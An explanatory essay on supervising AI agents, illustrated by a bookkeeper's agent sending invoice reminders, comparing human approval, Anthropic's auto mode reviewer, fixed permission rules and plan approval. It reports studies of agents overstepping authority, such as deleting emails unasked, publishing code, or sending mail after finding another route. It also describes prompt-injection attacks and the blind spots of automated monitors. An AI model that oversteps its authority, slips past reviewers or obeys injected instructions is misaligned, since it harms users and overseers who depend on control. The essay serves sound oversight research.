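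Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. It says effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It therefore advises against rules that require human approval of every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

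The study counts approvals and interruptions, not the errors that got through, so it cannot show which form of oversight is safer. Experienced users may simply take on harder tasks that need more help. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in people using it with less friction.

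Coding is an easy case for this kind of supervision, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a programmer can test the code before releasing it. But an email reaches the customer within seconds. If the bookkeeper notices the wrong amounts after the 20th reminder and stops the agent, the other 180 customers won't get an incorrect reminder, but the first 20 will already have received one.

Claude also provides a check by stopping on its own to ask questions, which it does more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The "stop and ask" rules in the invoice skill build on this behaviour, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

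### Where supporters keep a gate

Most supporters of earned autonomy still want a person to approve the gravest actions, at least until the agent has a long record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and permanently requires approval for some irreversible or far-reaching actions, where a mistake would do more harm than the agent's record can justify risking. It also advises most teams not to give agents full autonomy over most consequential actions for now, because the evidence is limited. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing in which the agent edits the user's own workflow files freely but needs approval each time it submits a job. Its developers would remove that requirement only with evidence that the agent can do the work reliably without human correction.

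The commercial proposals tend to let agents do more on their own. At AWS's top tier, agents act without any prior human approval, although AWS asks for human approval of critical decisions in its separate security guidance. Schachter keeps high-stakes messages as drafts until the agent has earned enough trust to send them alone. Schachter's rules also forbid sending emails to publishers automatically after a short delay in which the user can cancel, but a reply to a publisher goes out this way in one of the article's examples.

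Once the bookkeeper's agent has a good enough record, it could eventually send ordinary reminders without her approval, if the sum is modest and the address hasn't changed. She would still have to approve any email with an attachment other than the customer's own invoice, even after the agent had sent 3,000 emails without a mistake.

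## The case for automated review and limits set in advance

The bookkeeper has options besides reading all 200 reminders or trusting the agent to get them right. An automated reviewer, meaning a second model that judges each action the agent proposes, could approve the emails in her place and hold back only those that look wrong. Ordinary software could enforce limits she set beforehand, such as a ban on attachments. Or she could approve the agent's plan once, before it emails anyone.

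### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented automated reviewer. It gives programmers who are tired of approving every command an option short of switching off all the checks, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations.

Many actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which allow particular actions, forbid them, or require it to ask the user first. It ignores any "allow" rule so broad that it would let every command run. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the agent's working folder, which a programmer can inspect and reverse later. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including calls to outside services such as a mail account.

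The reviewer is itself a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and written instructions for the project, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which the agent could use to talk it into a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer got worse at catching actions beyond what the user had asked for or authorised. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

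The review has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding.

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent learns the reason and normally keeps working by looking for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. Anthropic says auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the request or a skill relies on them. The "stop and ask" rules in the bookkeeper's skill should therefore still work, but Claude may raise fewer doubts of its own.

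### What the reviewer missed

In tests accompanying the March 2026 launch, Anthropic ran the reviewer on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also ran it on 52 real cases of overreach, which employees had refused at the time or somebody had flagged afterwards. The reviewer let 17% of these through, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

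The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreach, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. That is too many interruptions for a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands. A bookkeeper emailing 200 reminders might still prefer to use the first stage alone. If the rates were the same for email, she would have to check about 17 of them by hand, and fewer bad ones would get past the reviewer.

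In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The same could happen if the bookkeeper wrote "sort out the overdue accounts" and the agent prepared to send the list of debtors to a collection agency. A reviewer might well identify this as a disclosure of confidential data and still treat her message as permission.

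Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current rules are strict as written. To clear a block, the user's message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. Applying that rule correctly still requires judgment from the reviewer.

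Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It warns against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

The 52 cases are all overreach, but two of the bookkeeper's three bad emails are ordinary mistakes, and the reviewer would probably not catch either. It would receive the reminder demanding 4,500 dollars, but not the lookup result showing a balance of 450. The reminder to the wrong customer would also look normal, because the reviewer cannot tell whether the address came from the right account. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against hidden instructions. The reviewer is more likely to catch the email with the list of debtors, because Anthropic's default rules block sensitive details in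 a message unless the user authorised them for that recipient. But it could do so only if the file's name or an earlier tool call revealed the contents.

Cursor, another maker of coding tools, took the opposite approach and lets its reviewer open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* explains that a command that runs a script may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. Such a reviewer could look up the invoice and notice the 450, but it would also be reading material that an outsider may have written, which AWS warns against.

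### From code to email

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for one type of subscription, and made it available to all Claude Code users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which the automated reviewer did at least as well as people (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic also strengthened the reviewer after outside testers attacked it, and the share of their attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

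Other developers have also adopted automated review. Cursor's reviewer is on by default for new users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this reviewer, which approves around 99% of the actions it checks. These figures don't measure how many of the approvals were right.

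On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People connect these apps to their email accounts. When 9to5Google reported that Claude could send Gmail messages, Anthropic promised on its help page that Claude would ask for approval before sending each one by default. Anthropic now limits that promise to sessions outside auto mode. Users who never changed a setting could therefore go from approving every email to approving almost none. They can bring back the approval requests by switching to manual approval or, where the option exists, setting the sending tool to "Always ask".

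The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classes Claude's sending of emails without confirmation as a hazard in its monitor of AI incidents. *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (OECD, 2026) mentions the risk of misdirected emails and breaches of privacy, but reports no sign of harm by August.

The evidence for the automated reviewer comes from programming, and Anthropic acknowledges in its October note that its data are specific to Claude Code. Anthropic's advice on email is also more cautious than its default. For work involving "money, messages sent as you, important files", its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* tells users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider approving each action manually. This advice covers invoice reminders, which involve both money and messages sent as the user.

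Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent that reads a user's email and sends messages for them. The auto mode reviewer approves the agent's actions, and another model checks every message for leaks of sensitive information. This second check is meant to catch mistakes like the attached list of debtors, but it isn't designed to catch errors like the wrong amount.

### A second model with the same blind spots

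One objection is that the reviewer is also a model that can make mistakes. If it comes from the same company as the agent and was trained on similar data, both may misinterpret a request in the same way. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, cites code review data suggesting that an AI reviewer makes fewer comments on code from its own maker's agent than on code from a rival's. But this could also be because the code had fewer problems.

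The 17% miss rate already includes some of this effect, because a Claude model reviewed real Claude agents' actions. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, since an action entered the test set only after somebody objected to it.

A model can also judge the same action differently from one run to the next. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases their reviewer allowed in six runs out of ten and blocked in the other four, and usually found that the policy was too vague. They could tighten the wording, but only for cases they had thought to test.

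Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. However, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's later study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which removes the need to review actions such as sending email.

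### Limits that ordinary software enforces

Draft-only access is the simplest limit of this kind. Drafting and sending are separate tools, and Anthropic lets users block tools individually. The bookkeeper would have to block replying and forwarding as well as sending, because an agent that can't send a new message could still forward an old one. If the agent can also open her mailbox in a browser, she would have to block that access too.

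With the sending tools blocked, all three bad emails would stay in her drafts folder, along with 197 good ones. She would still have to check 200 messages, although she could do so whenever she liked and correct them as she went. Other limits would let the agent send:

| Limit | What it would stop | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Send only to existing customers | An email to a stranger | All three bad emails, because every recipient is a customer |
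| Send at most 20 emails a day | The other 180, if she finds a fault in the first 20 | Any bad email among the first 20 |
| Attach nothing but the customer's own invoice | The list of debtors | The wrong amount and the wrong customer |
| Send only if a script finds that the recipient, amount and attachment match the invoice record | All three bad emails | The reminder to the customer who agreed by phone to pay next month |

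The list of approved recipients would not prevent these errors, but it would stop the attack Chi describes, in which a hidden instruction makes the agent send an invoice to an attacker's address.

A cap on volume does little against scattered mistakes. If three of the 200 reminders are wrong, there is only about a 27% chance that the first 20 include at least one. A cap works much better when a single fault affects every email. If the accounting system has exported last week's balances, a daily cap of 20 limits the wrong demands on the first day to 20. It protects the other 180 customers only if somebody checks the results before the next 20 emails go out.

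A company may want to forbid some actions altogether. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases and from permanently deleting emails, whatever the user's settings. Auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or do it personally. A model still decides whether an action is forbidden, so a hard deny can fail in the same way as any other review. A rule that blocks the sending tool by name doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

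A limit in the settings also lasts longer than an instruction in the conversation. If the bookkeeper writes "don't send anything until I've looked", auto mode's reviewer treats this as a reason to block sending. But Anthropic warns that the reviewer can lose the instruction when the harness compresses a long conversation, which is how Yue's instruction to OpenClaw disappeared. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for users who need a guarantee.

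Fixed rules cannot judge content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security rules that users write for Claude Code, gives the example of "never commit secrets", which permission rules can't enforce because they don't inspect file contents. A script can go further and compare an amount with a record, but it can't easily tell that a payment reminder threatens a loyal customer with court or mentions somebody else's debt.

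A model can read that paragraph, but it may approve a wrong number that a script would always catch. So the bookkeeper has good reason to use both, in the same order as Claude Code. Fixed rules apply first, and the model reviews whatever they don't decide.

### Approving the plan instead of the steps

The bookkeeper knows about the phone call, which a script or a second model would not, and she could mention it if the agent showed her its plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude reads files and explores, then writes a plan. The user can rewrite the plan before approving it, and Claude normally can't edit the user's code until the plan is approved. Anthropic introduced plan mode because people tune out repeated approval requests, and because the company finds that users mostly want a say in the overall strategy.

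People seem to take plans more seriously than requests to approve single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Many of those rejected plans probably came from users who wanted a different approach, so the figures aren't evidence that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

A plan also describes the work before the agent has done it. "Email every customer with an overdue invoice, using the balance in the accounting system" is a good plan, but all three bad emails could still result from it. After approval, something has to hold the agent to what the user approved. In the older version of Claude in Chrome's side panel, the plan names the websites that Claude will use, and Claude must ask before visiting any other. The newer version has no plan to approve. In Claude Code, a user who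 approves a plan can choose to continue in auto mode, which leaves the individual steps to the reviewer.

The bookkeeper could ask for a stricter plan, such as a table with 200 rows, each giving a customer, an address, an amount and an attachment. She can strike out the customer who phoned and compare the total with the overdue balance in the accounts. If one row says 4,500 dollars instead of 450, the total will be 4,050 dollars too high. The harness could then send only emails that match a row she approved, so an error the agent made while writing an email would fail the match. A wrong address already in the table would get through unless she recognised it or a script checked it against the customer's account.

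## Do people catch the wrong action when they are asked to approve it?

Approval protects the bookkeeper's customers only if she notices what is wrong, whether she is approving single emails or a table with 200 rows. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops. Two experiments published in August 2026 measured it for people supervising agents. People caught about 14% of dangerous actions in one experiment and about 60% of unrequested actions in the other.

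### One dangerous command in a coding session

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

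Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were asked to approve. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated reviewer did equally well throughout.

This decline is called approval fatigue. People pay less attention as they approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, call it a core weakness of approval requests, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

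But fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking "allow" from earlier work with agents, or they may not have understood the commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them developers. Showing them the commands afterwards and asking whether they were dangerous would have helped to tell whether the testers weren't paying attention or didn't recognize the danger.

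The test conditions could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was about to replace human approval with its own reviewer.

The study also shows that a person would have added little to the automated reviewer. The reviewer let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point. The bookkeeper might catch more of the errors that an automated reviewer misses in her emails, because she can know about things the reviewer can't, such as a customer's phone call.

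### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions. That rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because users who read every request would approve just as many if only 3% were objectionable. But the testers who had already seen 50 requests refused a clearly dangerous command only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse any command. If the two groups behave alike, users who have seen many requests barely distinguish dangerous ones from harmless ones.

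Many users also stop the requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If a company requires approval for every action but lets users change the settings, its users may therefore be asked to approve very few actions.

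*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust. People may approve because of habit, fatigue or a deadline. If approvals lead to more independence for an agent, as in Schachter's system, the agent may therefore gain independence because its reviewer was tired.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, 7 meant harm as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under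 auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison was not randomised, because users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and those who did may have had different skills or given their agents different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when both modes have the same number of harmful sessions. For example, if each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm, but the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the system often flags sessions in which the reviewer has already blocked something.

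Some of the harm in the manual sessions may also have come from actions that nobody reviewed. Many users write broad "allow" rules, which still apply under manual approval but which auto mode sets aside. The flagged sessions are therefore some evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people actually use it, but weaker evidence that it is safer than a person who reads each request.

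### Everyday actions in plain words

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied tasks closer to the bookkeeper's. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day as it sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

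Yan divided the participants among three designs:

| Design | What the participant did | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Allowed or refused all 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Automated screening | Decided the 10 actions that a model had referred to them | 53.9% |
| Rules written in advance | Set a rule for each of four kinds of action, then decided whatever the rules left open | 39.6% |

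Participants completed nearly all the necessary actions in every design, so the people who blocked more overreach weren't simply refusing everything.

In the screening design, the ten actions that the model referred to people included all seven cases of overreach, but people approved 46% of them. Blocking all ten actions instead of asking would have stopped every case of overreach. It would also have stopped three actions that the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

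The rules did worse mainly because most of them left the decision to a later approval request. The 35 participants in this group each wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. From the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Those rules sent 199 cases of overreach back to the participants, who approved 133, or two thirds. "Never" rules blocked another 31, and "allow" rules let 15 through.

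An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. The assistant had no legitimate reason to read private information that day, so a "never" rule would not have hindered its work, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants also contradicted opinions they had given before the task, when they judged sample actions. They approved 24 of the 56 requests that matched actions they had said the assistant should never take.

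It is less clear why people who had written rules approved so much more than people who decided every action, who approved only 40% of the overreach. Selection could explain some of the difference, because participants who felt strongly about an action may have chosen "never" and so received no requests for it. But the 39.6% in the table already includes what the "never" rules blocked, so selection can't explain the lower total. People who had set rules may have assumed that any request reaching them was acceptable in principle, though Yan didn't test this.

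Participants were also not all randomly assigned, since Yan later added people to the rules group alone. Among the 94 who were originally randomized, the rules still blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action. In the full sample, the difference between rules and automated screening could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How both results can be true

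A catch rate depends on what people are reviewing and under what conditions, and the two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants approving each action |
|---|---|---|
| How rare the bad action was | One per session | Seven of 18 |
| Requests before the first bad one | Sometimes more than 50 | Two or five |
| What they read | A computer command | A sentence such as "Read your private messages" |
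| What counted as wrong | A clearly dangerous command | Anything outside the assigned tasks |
| Caught | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The number of earlier requests can account for only a few percentage points of the gap, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in a session. The rarity of dangerous requests probably matters more. Yan's participants saw overreach within the first six actions and repeatedly after that, so they had reason to keep looking for it. A tester who has seen only harmless requests has little reason to expect a dangerous one.

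Yan's participants also had an easier job in two ways. They were told to treat the task "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the requests interrupted the testers' coding. Just before starting, Yan's participants had also answered questions about an assistant that bought unrequested extras, posted public updates and read private messages, so they had already considered most of the kinds of overreach they then encountered.

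The definition of a wrong action, by contrast, makes people look worse at catching them. One of the seven cases was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people approving each action allowed, many of them probably because they found it helpful. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreach. Someone who approves a 12-dollar travel insurance policy because they think it is sensible hasn't missed anything either, but Yan counted it as overreach because the task didn't include it.

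The bookkeeper's batch resembles Anthropic's experiment in that only three of the 200 emails are wrong, and she may have approved a hundred good ones before the first bad one. She can also read the messages, as people could in Yan's experiment. If she had a 13.6% chance of catching each bad email, independently of the others, all three would go out about 64% of the time. If that chance were 59.6%, she would still stop all three only 21% of the time. Neither experiment tested errors that look normal until someone compares them with the invoice, such as a demand for 4,500 dollars instead of 450.

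### Checking without finding the error

A reviewer can look carefully and still miss that kind of error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks provided. The programmers knew those checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Their confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have revealed little about whether they had missed something.

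The programmers did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 attempts, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they misread it. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

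Programmers fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at the billing task but only 8% of attempts at another, so a single catch rate for "human review" would be misleading even for the same people using the same software. For the bookkeeper, rereading the email is like rerunning the supplied example. She needs to see the invoice beside the email and know to compare the balance.

Researchers described these failures long before AI agents. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the "irony of automation": operators lose skill and awareness as a machine does more of their work, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Later studies described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays, people miss rare targets more often than common ones. People have also long clicked through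 consent notices that look like ones they have seen before.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this history to agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". If the bookkeeper stops writing reminders herself, she may gradually forget which customers have unusual terms, the knowledge that makes her review useful. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to keep human review but design it around what people can actually do.

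### Asking less often

Fewer requests should help if fatigue is the problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two imaginary systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second has more oversight but can be less safe, because the reviewer stops paying attention. The paper therefore treats the reviewer's attention as a limited budget.

The share of all bad emails that a reviewer stops is the share she sees multiplied by the share of those she catches. If she catches 13.6% of the bad emails when she reads all 200, then a filter that shows her only 20 emails but hides one bad email in three helps her stop more of them overall, as long as she catches more than about 20% of the bad ones she sees.

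Having fewer requests to review doesn't always help people catch overreach. In Yan's study, automated screening cut the number of requests from 18 to ten without hiding any overreach, and participants spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of eight, but they didn't block any more of the overreach. They probably weren't very tired to begin with, though, since a session had only 18 actions and lasted about 11 minutes. Anthropic's decline from 17% to 5% suggests that shorter sessions would help but leave most of the problem in place.

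Someone must also decide which actions need approval. Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions, and they agreed only moderately about which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company would do better to set its own list of actions that need approval than to expect reviewers to agree case by case.

### Stating the consequences

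*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better approval requests lead to better decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the individual invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and asking to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem isn't visible in the request.

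Eighty volunteers each decided 12 requests, half of them bad, using one of four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
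| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Hossain and colleagues can't rule out that the extra sentence had no effect on unsafe approvals, because only 20 users saw each screen. The better screens also took longer to review. At 33 seconds each, the bookkeeper's 200 reminders would take nearly two hours, compared with 54 minutes with the short description.

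Even with the short description, the volunteers stopped 45% of the bad requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because they were volunteers and judged different requests, but it suggests that people catch much more when half the requests are bad. A screen that works well in that setting might do far worse when only three requests in 200 are bad. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of bad requests in future studies.

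A sentence such as "this attachment lists what every customer owes" would probably have kept the debtors' list from being sent, but it has to come from a reliable source. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built to find such consequences detected 89% of violations in a separate test. When it misses one, the reviewer sees a reassuring screen, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether people notice a wrong summary. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests also show whether the user can recover from the action, which would help the bookkeeper focus on the emails she can't take back.

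Another approach is to make reviewers think before they approve. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI model's plans for writing tasks. Some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance on the AI most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both kinds may not have helped. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so choosing the design they preferred would have meant choosing a less effective one.

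The bookkeeper's plan depends on the accounting system recording every agreement about late payment. If the agent asked her once whether it does, she might remember the customer who phoned. If it asked her again for each of 200 emails, she would soon click through without thinking about the question.

### Planted errors and separate reviewers

If bad emails are too rare to keep a reviewer alert, a company can add some. The harness would insert a false reminder into the batch, record whether the reviewer refused it, and never send it, even if she approved it. This would test whether she is still reading, as Weber and Taneja recommend, and could also make her read more carefully.

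Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that programmers are more alert after seeing an agent fail, but the effect didn't last. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after one in which the agent had visibly failed, programmers fixed the defect in 12 of 24 attempts. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. The second figure is tentative because it comes from just six people. If attention does fade after a single good result, a few planted errors in a batch of 200 would do little to keep reviewers alert.

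Feedback may work better than surprise. After the first three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests telling the bookkeeper which planted errors she missed and how she could have spotted them, not just her score.

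A company could also ask somebody else to review the emails. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to both get the work done and supervise the agent, and approving quickly helps with the first. They recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to recognise fatigue. A colleague who doesn't need the reminders sent by five o'clock has less reason to rush. But the colleague doesn't know about the phone call. Anthropic's testers also had no project of their own to finish, and they still approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

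### Real email over several weeks

None of these experiments measured how well people review real outgoing messages as part of their job. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where AI models draft replies to patients and clinicians decide what to send.

Clinicians treat AI-drafted replies to patients differently from how programmers treat an agent's commands. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts over about ten months. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real trials nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. The low use doesn't prove that clinicians reviewed the drafts carefully, since many of the patients' messages needed no reply. But a poor draft may be easier to turn down than a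 poor command, because a clinician can ignore a draft and nothing is sent, while ignoring a permission request holds up the programmer's agent.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, checked AI-drafted messages to patients at Stanford for errors. A model that could consult similar past replies flagged at least one error in 307 of 1,570 drafts, or about 20%. The true share may be higher, because in a sample of 100 drafts the model found errors in 36 and a physician found them in 57. Clinicians who review such drafts therefore have many errors to catch, but these counts don't show how many they corrected before sending.

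A better experiment would follow office workers who approve an agent's real emails for several weeks. Researchers would randomly assign them to review every message, only those a filter selects, or a table of the whole batch. They would plant wrong amounts, recipients and attachments at a realistic rate, and check a sample of the sent emails against company records to find errors they hadn't planted. They would also count the good emails that reviewers refused. This would show whether the catch rate keeps falling or levels off over several weeks, which an 11-minute session can't.

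A single company would struggle to answer the question. If the bookkeeper's employer planted two wrong reminders in each monthly batch, it would have 20 results after ten months. If she caught 12 of them, her true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

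## How often do capable models with good skills overstep or err?

A weak reviewer matters less when the agent writes fewer bad emails. If the bookkeeper's agent wrote only one bad reminder every ten monthly batches, she would let through only about one a year, even if she were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers.

An agent with a capable model and tested skills can still fail by overstepping its authority or by doing an authorised job badly. Researchers measured both kinds of failure in 2026, mostly on tasks harder than sending an invoice reminder.

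### One run in five, under pressure

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user called Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already deleted a handful of promotional emails. Unlike Yue, Emily has lost nothing of value, but Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure.

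The AuthorizationBench benchmark has 286 tasks. Each specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that would go beyond it. In one task, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it had first overstepped by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply under the user's account. The researchers left every forbidden action technically possible but made sure that no task required one.

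Each task was run with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best combination of harness and effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with the model about overreach in 97.

About 37% of this overreach came from tasks in which, as in Emily's case, the forbidden action did no direct harm. So in roughly 12% of all runs, the agent did something both unauthorised and directly harmful, such as exposing private information or spending money.

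Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents take more care when more is at stake, using 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Finishing the job and staying within it

Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, and about as often in the runs where they didn't complete it. A test that checked only the result would have passed 1,209 runs in which an agent overstepped.

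A task counts as complete if the agent gets one result, but the agent needs authority for everything it does on the way there and afterwards. The bookkeeper's agent could send 200 perfect reminders and also cancel an invoice that a customer disputes, and checking the reminders wouldn't reveal the cancellation. An agent can also be good at the work without knowing what the bookkeeper would have allowed.

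*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that rewarding coding agents for finishing tasks teaches them to keep trying after they have stopped making progress, sometimes by taking actions nobody authorised. Suppose an agent has to send a demand to a customer whose account has no email address. The agent should stop and ask, but one trained to finish might find a general address on the customer's website and send the demand there, where anyone in the office could read it.

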